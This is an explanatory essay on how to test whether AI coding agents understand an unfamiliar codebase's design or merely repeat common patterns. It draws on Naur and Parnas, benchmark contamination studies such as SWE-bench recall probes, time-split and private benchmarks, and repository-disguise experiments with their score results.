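# Testing whether an AI model improves an unfamiliar codebase or repeats common patterns

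## The claimed leap in AI coding, and what understanding a codebase would mean

A coding agent is an AI program that changes software on request. It uses a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Ordinary software lets the model open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Since early 2026, prominent programmers have said that these agents abruptly went from barely working to working. Others reply that typing out code was never the hard part of the job, and that the agents still don't understand the systems they change. The argument is hard to settle because neither side usually says what observation would prove it wrong.

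### The claim and its critics

The most quoted version of the claim comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on 26 February, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks". He attributed the change to higher-quality models that stay coherent for longer and can keep working through large tasks. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his example, a dashboard for analysing video. He typed the task in plain English, and the agent completed it in 30 minutes, resolving problems along the way. Three months earlier, the same work would have taken him a weekend. He still thought the agents needed a person for direction, judgement,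 taste and oversight.

In October 2025 Karpathy had said nearly the opposite. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about ten years. The reversal is smaller than it looks because, as Willison (2025) pointed out, Karpathy was using "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern, who remembers what you told them last week. Willison considered coding agents that run tools in a loop already very good. But Karpathy had complained about those too, saying that Claude Code and Codex were "net unhelpful" in writing nanochat, his newly released project of about 8,000 lines of code covering every step of building a ChatGPT clone.

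Karpathy told Patel that the models did well on boilerplate and on anything that occurs often on the internet, but kept misreading nanochat because they had "too much memory" of the typical ways of doing things. For example, when eight graphics processors train a model together, they have to share their gradients, the numbers that determine how each part of the model should be adjusted. The usual way to do this in PyTorch, a common library for machine learning, is a container called Distributed Data Parallel, or DDP. Karpathy had replaced DDP with his own synchronisation routine inside the optimiser, the part of the program that applies the adjustments, but the models kept suggesting DDP. They also added defensive error handling suited to a production system, though his assumptions made it unnecessary. A test of understanding has to catch suggestions like DDP, which is good code but was wrong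 for this repository.

According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, Karpathy went from about 80 percent manual coding in November 2025 to 80 percent agent coding in December. He believed the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". He also listed faults that sound like milder forms of the October ones. The models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, rarely asked for clarification, and wrote bloated 1,000-line constructions that they cut to 100 lines as soon as he objected.

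The October and February statements are also hard to compare because they concern different work. nanochat had its own design, which departed from common practice, while the dashboard was a new program with no earlier design to respect. Even if both reports are accurate, they don't show whether agents had become better at tasks like nanochat. Karpathy's January figures suggest they may well have, but the share of one person's coding done by agents combines easy jobs with hard ones.

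The claim has grown since. In late November 2026, Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* dated the first jump to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. He counted two more in 2026: a class of models in the summer that could brute-force their way to a goal if given the right tools, and a sharp gain in 3D modelling and game design in the autumn. He now thinks the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, can build more or less any program a person can imagine and clearly describe. He also says that he and many others spent the December holidays trying out the new tools, so the first jump may have seemed sudden partly because many programmers tried them at the same time. Only comparing successive models on one fixed measure can rule that out.

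The dissenters mostly concede that agents produce working code, though Alex Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, concedes less than most. He is a veteran developer who builds products on these models, and his essay of 26 September drew 473 points and 476 comments on the forum Hacker News within three days. He argues that software has become cheap to create, but that most of the cost of software in production lies in maintenance, reliability, security and scaling. He accepts that people can skip reading the code of personal tools, proofs of concept and throwaway scripts. In finance or aviation, he argues, somebody must answer for mistakes, and nobody can be responsible for what they don't understand. He attributes the agents' success to a feedback loop that returns errors to the model until most of them are "solved or hidden".

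These arguments differ a good deal in strength. The point about accountability may be right, but no test of a model is relevant to it, because even a flawless agent could not go to prison. The point about feedback loops seems weaker than Ewerlöf thinks, because human programmers rely on compilers and tests in much the same way. The serious part of it is his word "hidden", because a process that stops when the errors stop can leave code that runs but is still a bad fit. An experiment could check the claim about maintenance.

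*"Coding is solved" misses the point* (Waldek Mastykarz, 2026), a second dissent, gives a more concrete example of the missing knowledge. In Mastykarz's example, a programmer asked to "add a button" in a mature organisation must first find out which service owns the function, whether an API (a defined way for one program to call another) already exists for it, and why nobody built it before. Some of the answers are in the code, but others, such as which business constraints matter most, may exist only in people's heads. It would be unfair to mark an agent down for missing a fact that no file contains, but fair to do so if it guessed when it could have asked.

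In a text that Willison (2026) posted in March, a programmer writes that language models "don't understand the system" and don't know why a decision is right or wrong. If that is true, their work should show signs of it.

### From request to merge

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small task manager to study how agents choose between equally valid solutions. It is written in Python with Flask, a library for web services, and its files and their history form a repository, or codebase. The program has six endpoints, which are addresses where it answers requests from other software: create, update and list for tasks, and the same three for projects. Each endpoint has its own file. The agent must add a seventh endpoint that returns a single task belonging to a given project.

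The harness is the program that runs the agent. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the cycle it follows. The harness first assembles a context, all the text the model receives, consisting of standing instructions, the task, and a record of what has happened so far. The model may respond by requesting a tool, such as a command that prints the file for listing tasks. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record, and sends the model the longer context. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final response instead of another request. A harness with better search tools or fuller reports of test failures can raise the score of an unchanged model, so any result reflects both the model and the harness.

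*Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that a model draws its output partly at random, so the same request can lead to different changes on different runs, and one run is weak evidence. It also explains that the model's parameters stay fixed during use and that nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. An agent's information about a repository therefore comes either from training or from text that entered the context in the current session.

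The request doesn't specify whether the endpoint should return the task's identifier as the number 1 or the string "1", so the agent has to choose. The existing task endpoints use numbers. When the agent finishes, the researchers run hidden tests, automatic checks that the agent never sees, to decide whether the change counts as correct. These tests compare the identifier with the expected one and accept either a number or a string.

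The experiment ends there. On a working project, the change would become a pull request, a proposal to alter the repository, and a maintainer would read it and decide whether to merge it. If she knew of a phone app that treats every identifier as a number, she would send the string version back. But if the team had decided to move to strings and hadn't yet updated the old endpoints, she should refuse the numeric version, even though it matches all the code around it. The six files and the tests are the same in both cases, so the right decision depends on why the code is the way it is.

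### Design intent

Design intent is a name for those reasons and rules, whether or not anybody wrote them down. The idea is much older than language models. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, with the program text and its documentation as by-products. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of something means being able to do it well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of the code corresponds to and why it is as it is. The programmer can also see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where a modification belongs.

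Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A wrote one that worked very well. Group B, which wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, had the full annotated text, a great deal of written design discussion, and personal advice from group A. Several of group B's major proposals ignored facilities built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in its documentation, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's "power and simplicity". Group A's members saw this at once and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers then took over group B's compiler without that advice. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

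The compiler would presumably have worked correctly with Group B's patches. Naur argued that a programmer can usually make a desired modification in "many different ways, all correct", but that some extend the theory of the program naturally and others are inconsistent with it. He thought that only people who had the theory could tell them apart.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (David Parnas, 1972) describes a program small enough to understand in full. The program takes lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The text is stored in memory with four characters packed into each machine word. Parnas divided the program into modules, the separately written parts of a system, in two ways. In the conventional division, each module is a step in the processing,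 and every module has to work with the packed format. In the other division, only the line storage module works with that format. The other modules get characters by calling a function, CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r.

The second version follows the rule that nothing outside line storage touches the memory layout. Every module follows this rule, but a programmer could write the whole program without stating it in a comment. Suppose somebody asks an agent to add a feature that counts how often each letter occurs. The agent could read the packed memory directly, which is a natural approach and probably a fast one. The counts would be right and the tests would pass. But if someone later changed the packing, which should only require changing one module, the letter counts would go wrong.

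Parnas also noted that the two versions could conceivably be identical once the computer has assembled them into runnable form, differing only in the representations that people use to change, document and understand the program. If two systems can run identically and still differ this much in design, no test of running behaviour can tell them apart.

Rules of this kind can be made quite exact. *Theory of Code Space* (2026) studies artificial codebases, each with 15 or 16 planted rules, including forbidden dependencies between modules, required chains of processing, and parts that other code may reach only through a set interface. Each rule has at least one piece of evidence in a test file, the documentation or the structure itself. Real projects are less tidy. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) describes single review comments that mix performance, modularity and consistency,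 while the reason for a decision is in another pull request. The same decision can also take different forms in code, so checking compliance requires comparing meanings and can't be done by simply running the rule as a test. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a broader category, repository-specific norms, which includes written requirements and recommendations as well as conventions supported only by the source code.

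Two papers disagree about what Naur's argument means for coding agents. Naur held that a theory cannot be expressed in text, and that rebuilding one from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) draws the natural conclusion that the model cannot learn the theory, so the programmer must go on carrying it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues the reverse, that because agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, and the code is the main place where it is kept.

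Naur's case for impossibility looks weaker for machines than for documents. He reasoned that knowing a program depends on recognising similarities that no set of rules can capture, just as nobody can write down criteria for recognising a face. But a language model doesn't work from a written set of rules either, so his argument doesn't obviously apply to it. His evidence is also thin, a couple of cases that he knew at first or second hand. On the other side, *Knowledge as Code* shows at most that the theory would need to be in the code for agents to have it, not that it is there. Whoever is right about the metaphysics, Naur's contrast between the two groups still stands. Group A could do things with the compiler that group B could not, and anyone can look for the same difference in an agent's work.

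### Four predictions that can fail

Whether an AI agent understands code or matches patterns is a poor question for an experiment, because almost any result fits either answer. Predictions that an agent could visibly fail are more useful.

One prediction is that performance survives a change of names. In Parnas's program, the rule about memory depends on which module calls which, so renaming line storage and CHAR throughout leaves it unchanged. A disguised repository is a copy that behaves identically but has different names, order or local wording. An agent that works from the structure of the code should do about as well on this copy as on the original, while an agent that relies on having met something similar under the old names should do worse. The new names should be as meaningful as the old, because names carry real information and a human reader would also suffer if CHAR became F17.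 A good result alone doesn't prove very much, because a model may recognise a familiar algorithm whatever its parts are called.

Answers should also depend on having read the repository. A model asked why Parnas's program keeps an index of the circular shifts instead of storing them in full may well answer "to save memory" without having seen the code, and quite possibly be right. A prior-only control puts the same questions to the model without the repository and compares the results. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy called what a model absorbed in training a "hazy recollection" and said that text in its context works like working memory, so a model asked about a book does much better with the chapter in front of it. If supplying the code barely improves the answers, either the questions or the answers were generic. A large improvement shows that the model used the text, but not necessarily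 that it used it well, since a model can score by copying a helpful comment.

The nanochat episode supplies the sharpest of the four, which is that the model follows the repository where it departs from common practice. Most code is ordinary, so habit and knowledge of the repository usually lead to the same suggestion, and nobody can tell which produced it. In the case of DDP, they led to different ones. There is reason to expect better of current agents. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, when every existing endpoint went against the agents' default choice, they followed the endpoints in 359 of 360 trials. That was an easier test than Karpathy's, though, because the precedents all agreed and were in plain sight. In nanochat, a model had to see that one custom routine made a standard component redundant.

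Following the repository can also be wrong, because codebases contain plenty of mistakes, and an agent that copied a bug from a neighbouring file would deserve no credit. The prediction therefore applies only to departures from common patterns that somebody made for a reason. The cleanest way to get such a departure is to create one, by changing a design rule in a copy of the repository so that the usual pattern is now wrong. The same request then has different right answers in the original and in the copy.

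The last prediction is that later changes become easier. Parnas compared his two designs by listing decisions likely to change and asking how far each change would spread. A new input format affects one module in either design. If the text no longer fits in memory, or the character packing changes, every module of the conventional design has to be altered, but only one module of the second design. Storing the shifts in full instead of as an index also affects only one module of the second design, while in the conventional design it affects the alphabetiser and the output routines as well. A follow-on change test applies the same idea to an agent's work by measuring how hard the next change is after the one being tested.

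Hiding a design decision helps only if someone later revisits it, and it may make the program less efficient. Parnas warned that his preferred design would often have this problem if programmers implemented it in the ordinary way. In hindsight, he also found a mistake in that design. He had fixed the order of the circular shifts although the rest of the program didn't need a fixed order, which ruled out some simpler implementations.

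An agent can meet one of these predictions and fail another. It might handle renamed code without trouble but keep proposing DDP. Another agent might make a codebase easier to change through generic tidying, such as deleting dead code, which any competent programmer could do without learning why the software exists. The maintainer should still welcome that. The test of later changes bears on whether a change improves the code, while the other tests bear on whether it draws on the particulars of that code.

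### Why the contrast is one of degree

Recognising patterns is also part of understanding a program. Naur wrote that the quality of a programmer's theory depends largely on familiarity with "model solutions of typical problems". In his example, knowing Newton's mechanics takes more than knowing the central laws. It also takes the ability to see that pendulums and planets are both cases of them, which is a form of pattern recognition. Similarly, a programmer reading nanochat has to recognise the pattern of a gradient synchronisation routine to see that DDP would duplicate it.

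Human experts also misapply patterns, in ways that resemble the complaints about agents. Parnas traced the conventional division of his program to the flowchart, and called that approach "an outgrowth of all programmer training". He thought most programmers would have chosen the design he considered worse. Group B was a motivated team with the full documentation, and it still proposed patches. A test that group B would have failed can't by itself show that an agent lacks something all human programmers have. The test needs a comparison with people who know the codebase and, ideally, with capable people who don't.

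Coding advice varies in how much it depends on the facts of the particular codebase. Advice to write more tests depends on almost none of them and would suit nearly any project. Advice to obtain the letter counts through CHAR depends on at least one, the existence of a module responsible for the memory format. Group A's replies to group B presumably depended on many. An experimenter can test this dependence by changing a fact about the codebase and asking again. If Karpathy had used DDP in nanochat, a model that recommended keeping it would have been right, and the recommendation would have read much the same as the one that annoyed him.

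## Choosing code the model has not already seen

If a model had learned from a published essay explaining why nanochat doesn't use DDP, it could give sound advice about nanochat without analysing the code. Any test on public software has this problem. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, can make an agent seem to have worked out something it only remembered.

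### How public code becomes training data

People who assemble training data usually copy the latest version of each public repository. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker* that this copying happens shortly before the training cutoff, when collection stops, because a model trained on old copies would recommend outdated functions. If somebody fixed a bug in 2021, the training data therefore contains the fixed code, unless later work removed the fix. Wu and colleagues examined six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, made from real bug fixes. More than 85 percent of the repositories behind them are in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, and more than half of the fixes survive in later versions of the code. Release notes and online discussions may also describe the fixes in plain English.

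The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, released in 2023 and built from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the repository as it stood before anyone resolved it. Hidden tests then check the agent's change. The human-written change that originally resolved the issue is called the gold patch. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to screen the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became the industry's usual measure of coding agents. One of the 12 projects is Django, a popular web framework. A model given a Django bug from 2021 has probably been trained on a later version of Django in which the bug is fixed.

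Remembering code can help a model even when it doesn't recite a whole solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task in which the hidden tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task. Its written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1. The model could hardly have worked out that name from the old code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including this one.

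### What the models could recite

To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get the details from the model it was questioning. It could vary the instructions, the question and the prefill, which is a few opening words that the answering model has to continue from. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new information about the task the answer revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and OpenAI's staff read the examples before publishing them.

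GPT-5.2 received a prompt framed as a "memory game", with a Django task's identifier and part of its description, including the hint that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The model named the right file and method and produced the new condition word for word, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model recalled the condition and put it in the wrong place. The real patch puts the check after the lines that look for the username under an alternative field name. GPT-5.2 put it before them, where it would reject valid logins on any site that uses such a field.

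Claude Opus 4.5 received the identifier and subject of a task from Astropy, a library for astronomers, and returned the file, the method, the four lines of code that the fix had removed, and the comment above them verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier and a request for the full text, but it reproduced details of the task description and the patch, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

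OpenAI chose these examples because they were strong, and it doesn't report how often such cases occur. It found that every model it tested could do this for "certain tasks", so a high score doesn't prove skill, though this doesn't show how much of the score came from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were also broken, for reasons unrelated to memory.

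### The recall probe

A recall probe tests what information a model can give about a task's solution before it sees the repository. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) introduced the method in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave ten models the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 got 76 percent right.

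That number alone proves little. Projects name their files sensibly, so somebody who knows Django slightly could guess where the login code is, and some issues mention the path. The experiment is useful because of its controls. Liang and colleagues collected 245 similar tasks from seven popular repositories outside SWE-bench, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which models have presumably also seen in training. The highest score on these tasks was 53 percent according to the paper's text and 56 percent according to the accompanying chart. When the researchers left out issues that contained file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 47 percent on the outside repositories.

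o3 was also tested on other issues, mostly newer, from the same 12 projects. On those that didn't mention file paths, it identified the right file 50 percent of the time, almost as low as on the outside repositories. Most of its advantage therefore seems specific to the original tasks rather than due to general familiarity with the projects. Memory isn't the only possible reason, since human reviewers had selected the Verified tasks partly for clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess. But o3 also did well, at 63 percent, on older SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set, so I think most of the difference comes from exposure.

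Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, turned the idea into a graded procedure:

1. Human experts split the issue into small units of meaning and order them from broad to specific.
2. The model gets the task's identifier and a few of these units. It gets no files, no gold patch and no tests.
3. The experts compare its answer with the hidden solution, counting only task-specific content that the prompt hasn't yet revealed.
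4. They either reveal more of the issue and ask again, or stop and request more concrete evidence.
5. They sort the evidence into one of four grades: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or symbols (such as function names), recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of actual patch lines or test details.

Chen and colleagues found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks for every model they tested, and more than 18 percent of tasks reached the top grade. The second figure is more convincing, because a model can often guess a file or a plausible repair from a good description, and guessing gets easier with each round as more of the issue is revealed. They ran the probe only on SWE-bench Verified, so we can't tell how many tasks would have shown "leakage" in a model that had never been trained on them.

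Anyone using the probe should therefore add a control like the one Liang and colleagues had, by asking the model the same questions about issues filed after its release, ideally in repositories of similar size and fame. They should drop any task for which the model recalls lines of the patch. For the weaker grades, they should check whether the candidate tasks score higher than the controls. Even a clean result is only moderately reassuring, because the model may contain information that the questions failed to bring out.

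Easier checks are weaker. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' finished patches with the gold patches and found too little overlap for verbatim copying. Wu and colleagues explain that such a comparison can mislead in both directions, because a model may arrive at the same patch by reasoning, or remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) takes a steep drop in scores on its chosen codebases as a sign that they were absent from training. They may well have been, but harder questions would produce the same drop.

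### How much memory adds to a score

To estimate how much prior exposure to the fixes raises scores, Wu and colleagues removed the tasks whose fixes were probably in each model's training data and recalculated the scores. The best GPT-4 entry on SWE-bench Verified fell from 22.4 percent to 12.9 percent, and the best GPT-5 entry fell from 71.8 percent to 64.4 percent. Across the models they compared, the relative loss shrank from 42.5 percent for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 5.2 percent for a model released in May 2025.

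If that is right, contamination distorts the scores of strong models less than OpenAI's examples might suggest. But a "clean" task is often one whose fix later disappeared from the code, and models may still have trained on that fix in older copies of the repository, which would hide part of the effect. The loss was also larger on harder tasks. On those that would take a person one to four hours, each of the ten leading entries lost more than 20 percent of its score, although only 21 to 25 such tasks remained after filtering, so one or two successes noticeably change a score.

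Having the fix in the training data doesn't guarantee success either. The researchers found 30 tasks that all ten leading entries failed even though the fix had probably been in the training data. In 16 of them the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

These figures may understate the problem for a test of design understanding, because they measure knowledge of a particular fix. Django's documentation, conference talks and years of forum posts also explain why it is built the way it is. Even if a tester removed every contaminated bug, the model could still have seen those explanations.

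### Where to find unseen code

The easiest way to find code a model has not seen is to use only issues filed after the model's release. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the collection of such issues in *SWE-rebench*. They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories and kept those that resolved an issue and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, succeeding for at least one task in 31 percent of the repositories. This produced 21,336 tasks, from which they chose 294 for the benchmark. Its leaderboard marks any score that includes issues older than the model. SWE-bench Live works similarly and has 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

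Models do worse on the fresh tasks. One version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified but 21.3 percent of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Some of that gap must come from task quality, since SWE-rebench's automatic filter lets through unclear issues and faulty tests that human reviewers would have removed. But poor tasks should have hurt other models too, and while DeepSeek-V3 lost nearly half its score, Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 11.3 percent to 9.3, which suggests that familiarity also contributed. Chen and colleagues found better evidence by disguising the repository. This lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 11 points on SWE-bench Verified but did not lower it on 110 tasks newer than the model, as one would expect if familiarity had helped only with the old tasks.

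Time-split tasks are realistic because real users filed the issues and real maintainers merged the fixes. But they go out of date with every new model, which makes it harder to compare this year's model with last year's. Badertdinov and colleagues publish their tasks partly as training material, so models may become familiar with the format even when each issue is new. An agent may also find the existing solution instead of deriving one, a risk that Snorkel AI (2026) calls inherent in benchmarks built from real-world data. The most serious weakness for testing design intent is that only the issue is new, while the repository may be fifteen years old and thoroughly familiar to the model.

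Licensed private code avoids testing a model on code it has already seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks from production codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. The codebases include an events app with more than 200,000 users and a consumer finance platform that processes bank statements. In a sample task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside provider based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the provider rejects an address, the service must report the problem but still issue the invoice. The agent has to find out how the existing code represents these cases.

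Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each of ten tasks, 640 runs in all. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI with 33.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI with 31.2. GLM 5.3 scored 28.8 percent, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 both 23.8, Kimi K3 18.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.2. With so few tasks, small differences in score mean very little.

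Agents may do badly on Real-SWE because its tasks are harder than public ones, not because they can't rely on memory, and there is no public counterpart of equal difficulty to compare it with. An older comparison, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, also lacks tasks matched for difficulty. It reports that Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7 percent on the public tasks to 17.8 on the private ones, and GPT-5 from 23.1 to 14.9. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a matched control, a set of unreleased tasks as difficult as the public ones. Even with this control, it cautions, the difference in scores combines the effects of exposure to the solutions, familiarity with the repositories, and years of tuning agents on the public benchmark.

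Private code provides the most realistic test, but it is expensive to obtain because the tester has to persuade a company to license it and build a working copy of the company's services. Outsiders can't inspect the code or check the grading. This matters more when the tester has something to sell, and Specific Labs is a commercial company. A model may also have seen private code already, since engineers at these businesses may have used coding agents on it, and whether the agent's provider can train on it depends on the contract. Scale Labs uses a cheaper legal barrier for the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which draws on code under strong copyleft licences such as the GPL. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source, which may deter model developers from training on the code, but a tester can't verify that they avoided it.

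A third option is to keep the repository public and withhold the task. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked engineers to write new change requests for projects they knew well, and to solve them without publishing the solutions. The benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 76 remain private. The agents work offline, without access to each repository's later history. The researchers also compared the tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates.

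This takes a lot of skilled labour. The typical solution changes 471 lines, and each author also had to write a grader and get a senior engineer to approve the task. Thirty-nine experts contributed, but the final set contains work from only 17. But the tasks stay usable for longer than time-split ones, and somebody who knows the codebase decides what a maintainer would refuse. The requests are slightly less natural than real ones, because the authors wrote them for a test and the researchers selected the hardest. The maker is again a company, Toptal, whose freelancer network the authors came from.

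The ranking of models also changes between benchmarks that use code from different sources. Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra by 5 points on Real-SWE but scored 46.5 percent to Astra's 63.7 percent on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The two benchmarks use different tasks and harnesses, so this reversal isn't evidence about private code in particular. Still, a claim about "unseen code" based on one benchmark may not hold on another.

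Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that 98 of their tasks are changes to ordinary public projects whose code is probably in the training data, so their benchmark tests problem solving in "familiar-looking code". Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the whole codebase for the test, as Zhu and colleagues did with their task manager. With the artificial codebases in *Theory of Code Space*, the researchers also know every design rule because they planted it. A small codebase of this kind takes little work to write, and its author can keep it secret. But it has no users, no old mistakes and no decisions by former developers that somebody has to reconstruct. If a language model generates the code, the code will also tend to be full of the common patterns that the test is meant to avoid.

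### Unseen code can still be ordinary

New repositories often contain old material. Wu and colleagues applied their detector to 580 repositories created after three models' reported training cutoffs, and about 15 percent still looked memorised. One was a collection of Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. Some of the others may be false alarms, since the threshold would flag up to 29 of the 580 by chance, but the detector flagged 68 to 82 for each model.

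Even code that nobody copied can be easy to predict. The detector asks a model to complete snippets with a word that is rare elsewhere and that the preceding text doesn't give away. To set it up, the researchers needed to estimate how often a model succeeds on a repository it has never seen. The best setting for this rate was about 8 percent for Python and 20 percent for Java, a difference the researchers attribute to Java's more regular structure. So a model may correctly fill in about a fifth of these hard-to-guess words in unfamiliar Java code.

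Design is even more repetitive. A private web application for booking dental appointments might contain code no model has seen, yet still separate its database code, business rules and web pages into the usual three layers and handle logins as the framework's manual recommends. An agent could describe this design accurately after reading only the file names, and its standard suggestions would mostly be right. The billing service in Real-SWE is a partial example. It uses NestJS, a common framework that encourages a standard arrangement of files, so an agent can infer much of its structure from general knowledge. But the rules about who pays which tax are specific to the company, so the agent has to read the code to learn them.

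Code can also be familiar to a model but unusual in design. Parnas's indexing program has been a textbook example for half a century, so a model has almost certainly read about it, yet its design is unconventional. nanochat was both new and unusual. A tester needs code with both properties, and checking dates and licences establishes only that the code is new to the model.

To check the second, the tester can ask a maintainer to list decisions in which the project departs from common practice, with the reason for each. A model that has seen only a short description of the software then tries to predict them. Any decision it predicts correctly is too ordinary to be useful, even if the code is secret. If the dental application has no decisions left, the tester can still use it to check whether an agent completes work on new software, but an agent that ignored the application's design would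 do as well as one that understood it.

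## Disguising or altering a repository to expose reliance on familiar patterns

Even on new and unusual code, an agent's success doesn't show what it relied on. A tester can learn more by repeating the task in a disguised repository, which changes only surface details, and in an altered one, which changes a design rule. An agent that relies on familiar patterns will do worse in the disguised repository and will give the same answer in the altered one as it did in the original.

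### Four ways to disguise a task

Chen and colleagues built a system called SchrodingerRepo that disguises SWE-bench tasks in four ways:

1. **Reworded issue.** A language model paraphrases and reorders the bug report and drops incidental details. Another model restores any requirement that went missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
2. **Renamed namespace.** The system splits each of the project's own names into words and replaces each word consistently. Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a collection of database records, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Files and folders also get new names, while Python's own vocabulary and the names of outside libraries stay the same.
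3. **Reordered definitions.** Functions and classes within a file, and methods within a class, appear in a new random order, except where one has to come before another.
4. **Rewritten local code.** A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

A translator between the agent and the repository does the renaming without changing the files. It converts everything the agent reads into the new names and converts the agent's commands back before they run. After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers run the project's tests and keep the new version only if every test that passed before still passes and the tests that expose the bug still fail. They check for those failures because a model asked to rewrite faulty code might repair it by accident. Reviewers also compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals and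 confirmed that they posed the same problem.

Each task gets three disguises from different random seeds, and the reported scores are averages over the three. Generating new disguises also helps because a fixed set of disguised repositories could end up in training data.

### What happened to the scores

The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved under each disguise and the average number of actions per task before and after the full disguise.

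| Model | Original | Reworded issue | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 | 51 → 92 |

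With all four changes together, success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The top of that range is probably too high for the whole benchmark, because the researchers ran Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only on the 300 tasks where their recall probe had found the strongest signs of memory.

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, and for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, renaming alone caused as large a drop as the full disguise. The comparison isn't quite fair, because renaming covered the whole repository, while the researchers reordered and rewrote only the code that the gold patch touches, to save money. A few oddly written lines near the bug might even help an agent find it.

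The models kept between 75 and 92 percent of their original scores under the full disguise, so most of their success didn't depend on the code looking familiar.

Exploration to find the right place (moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small experiments) made up 83.6 percent of the extra actions for DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 81.6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek often ran bits of code to see what they did, while GPT-5.4-mini mostly read and searched.

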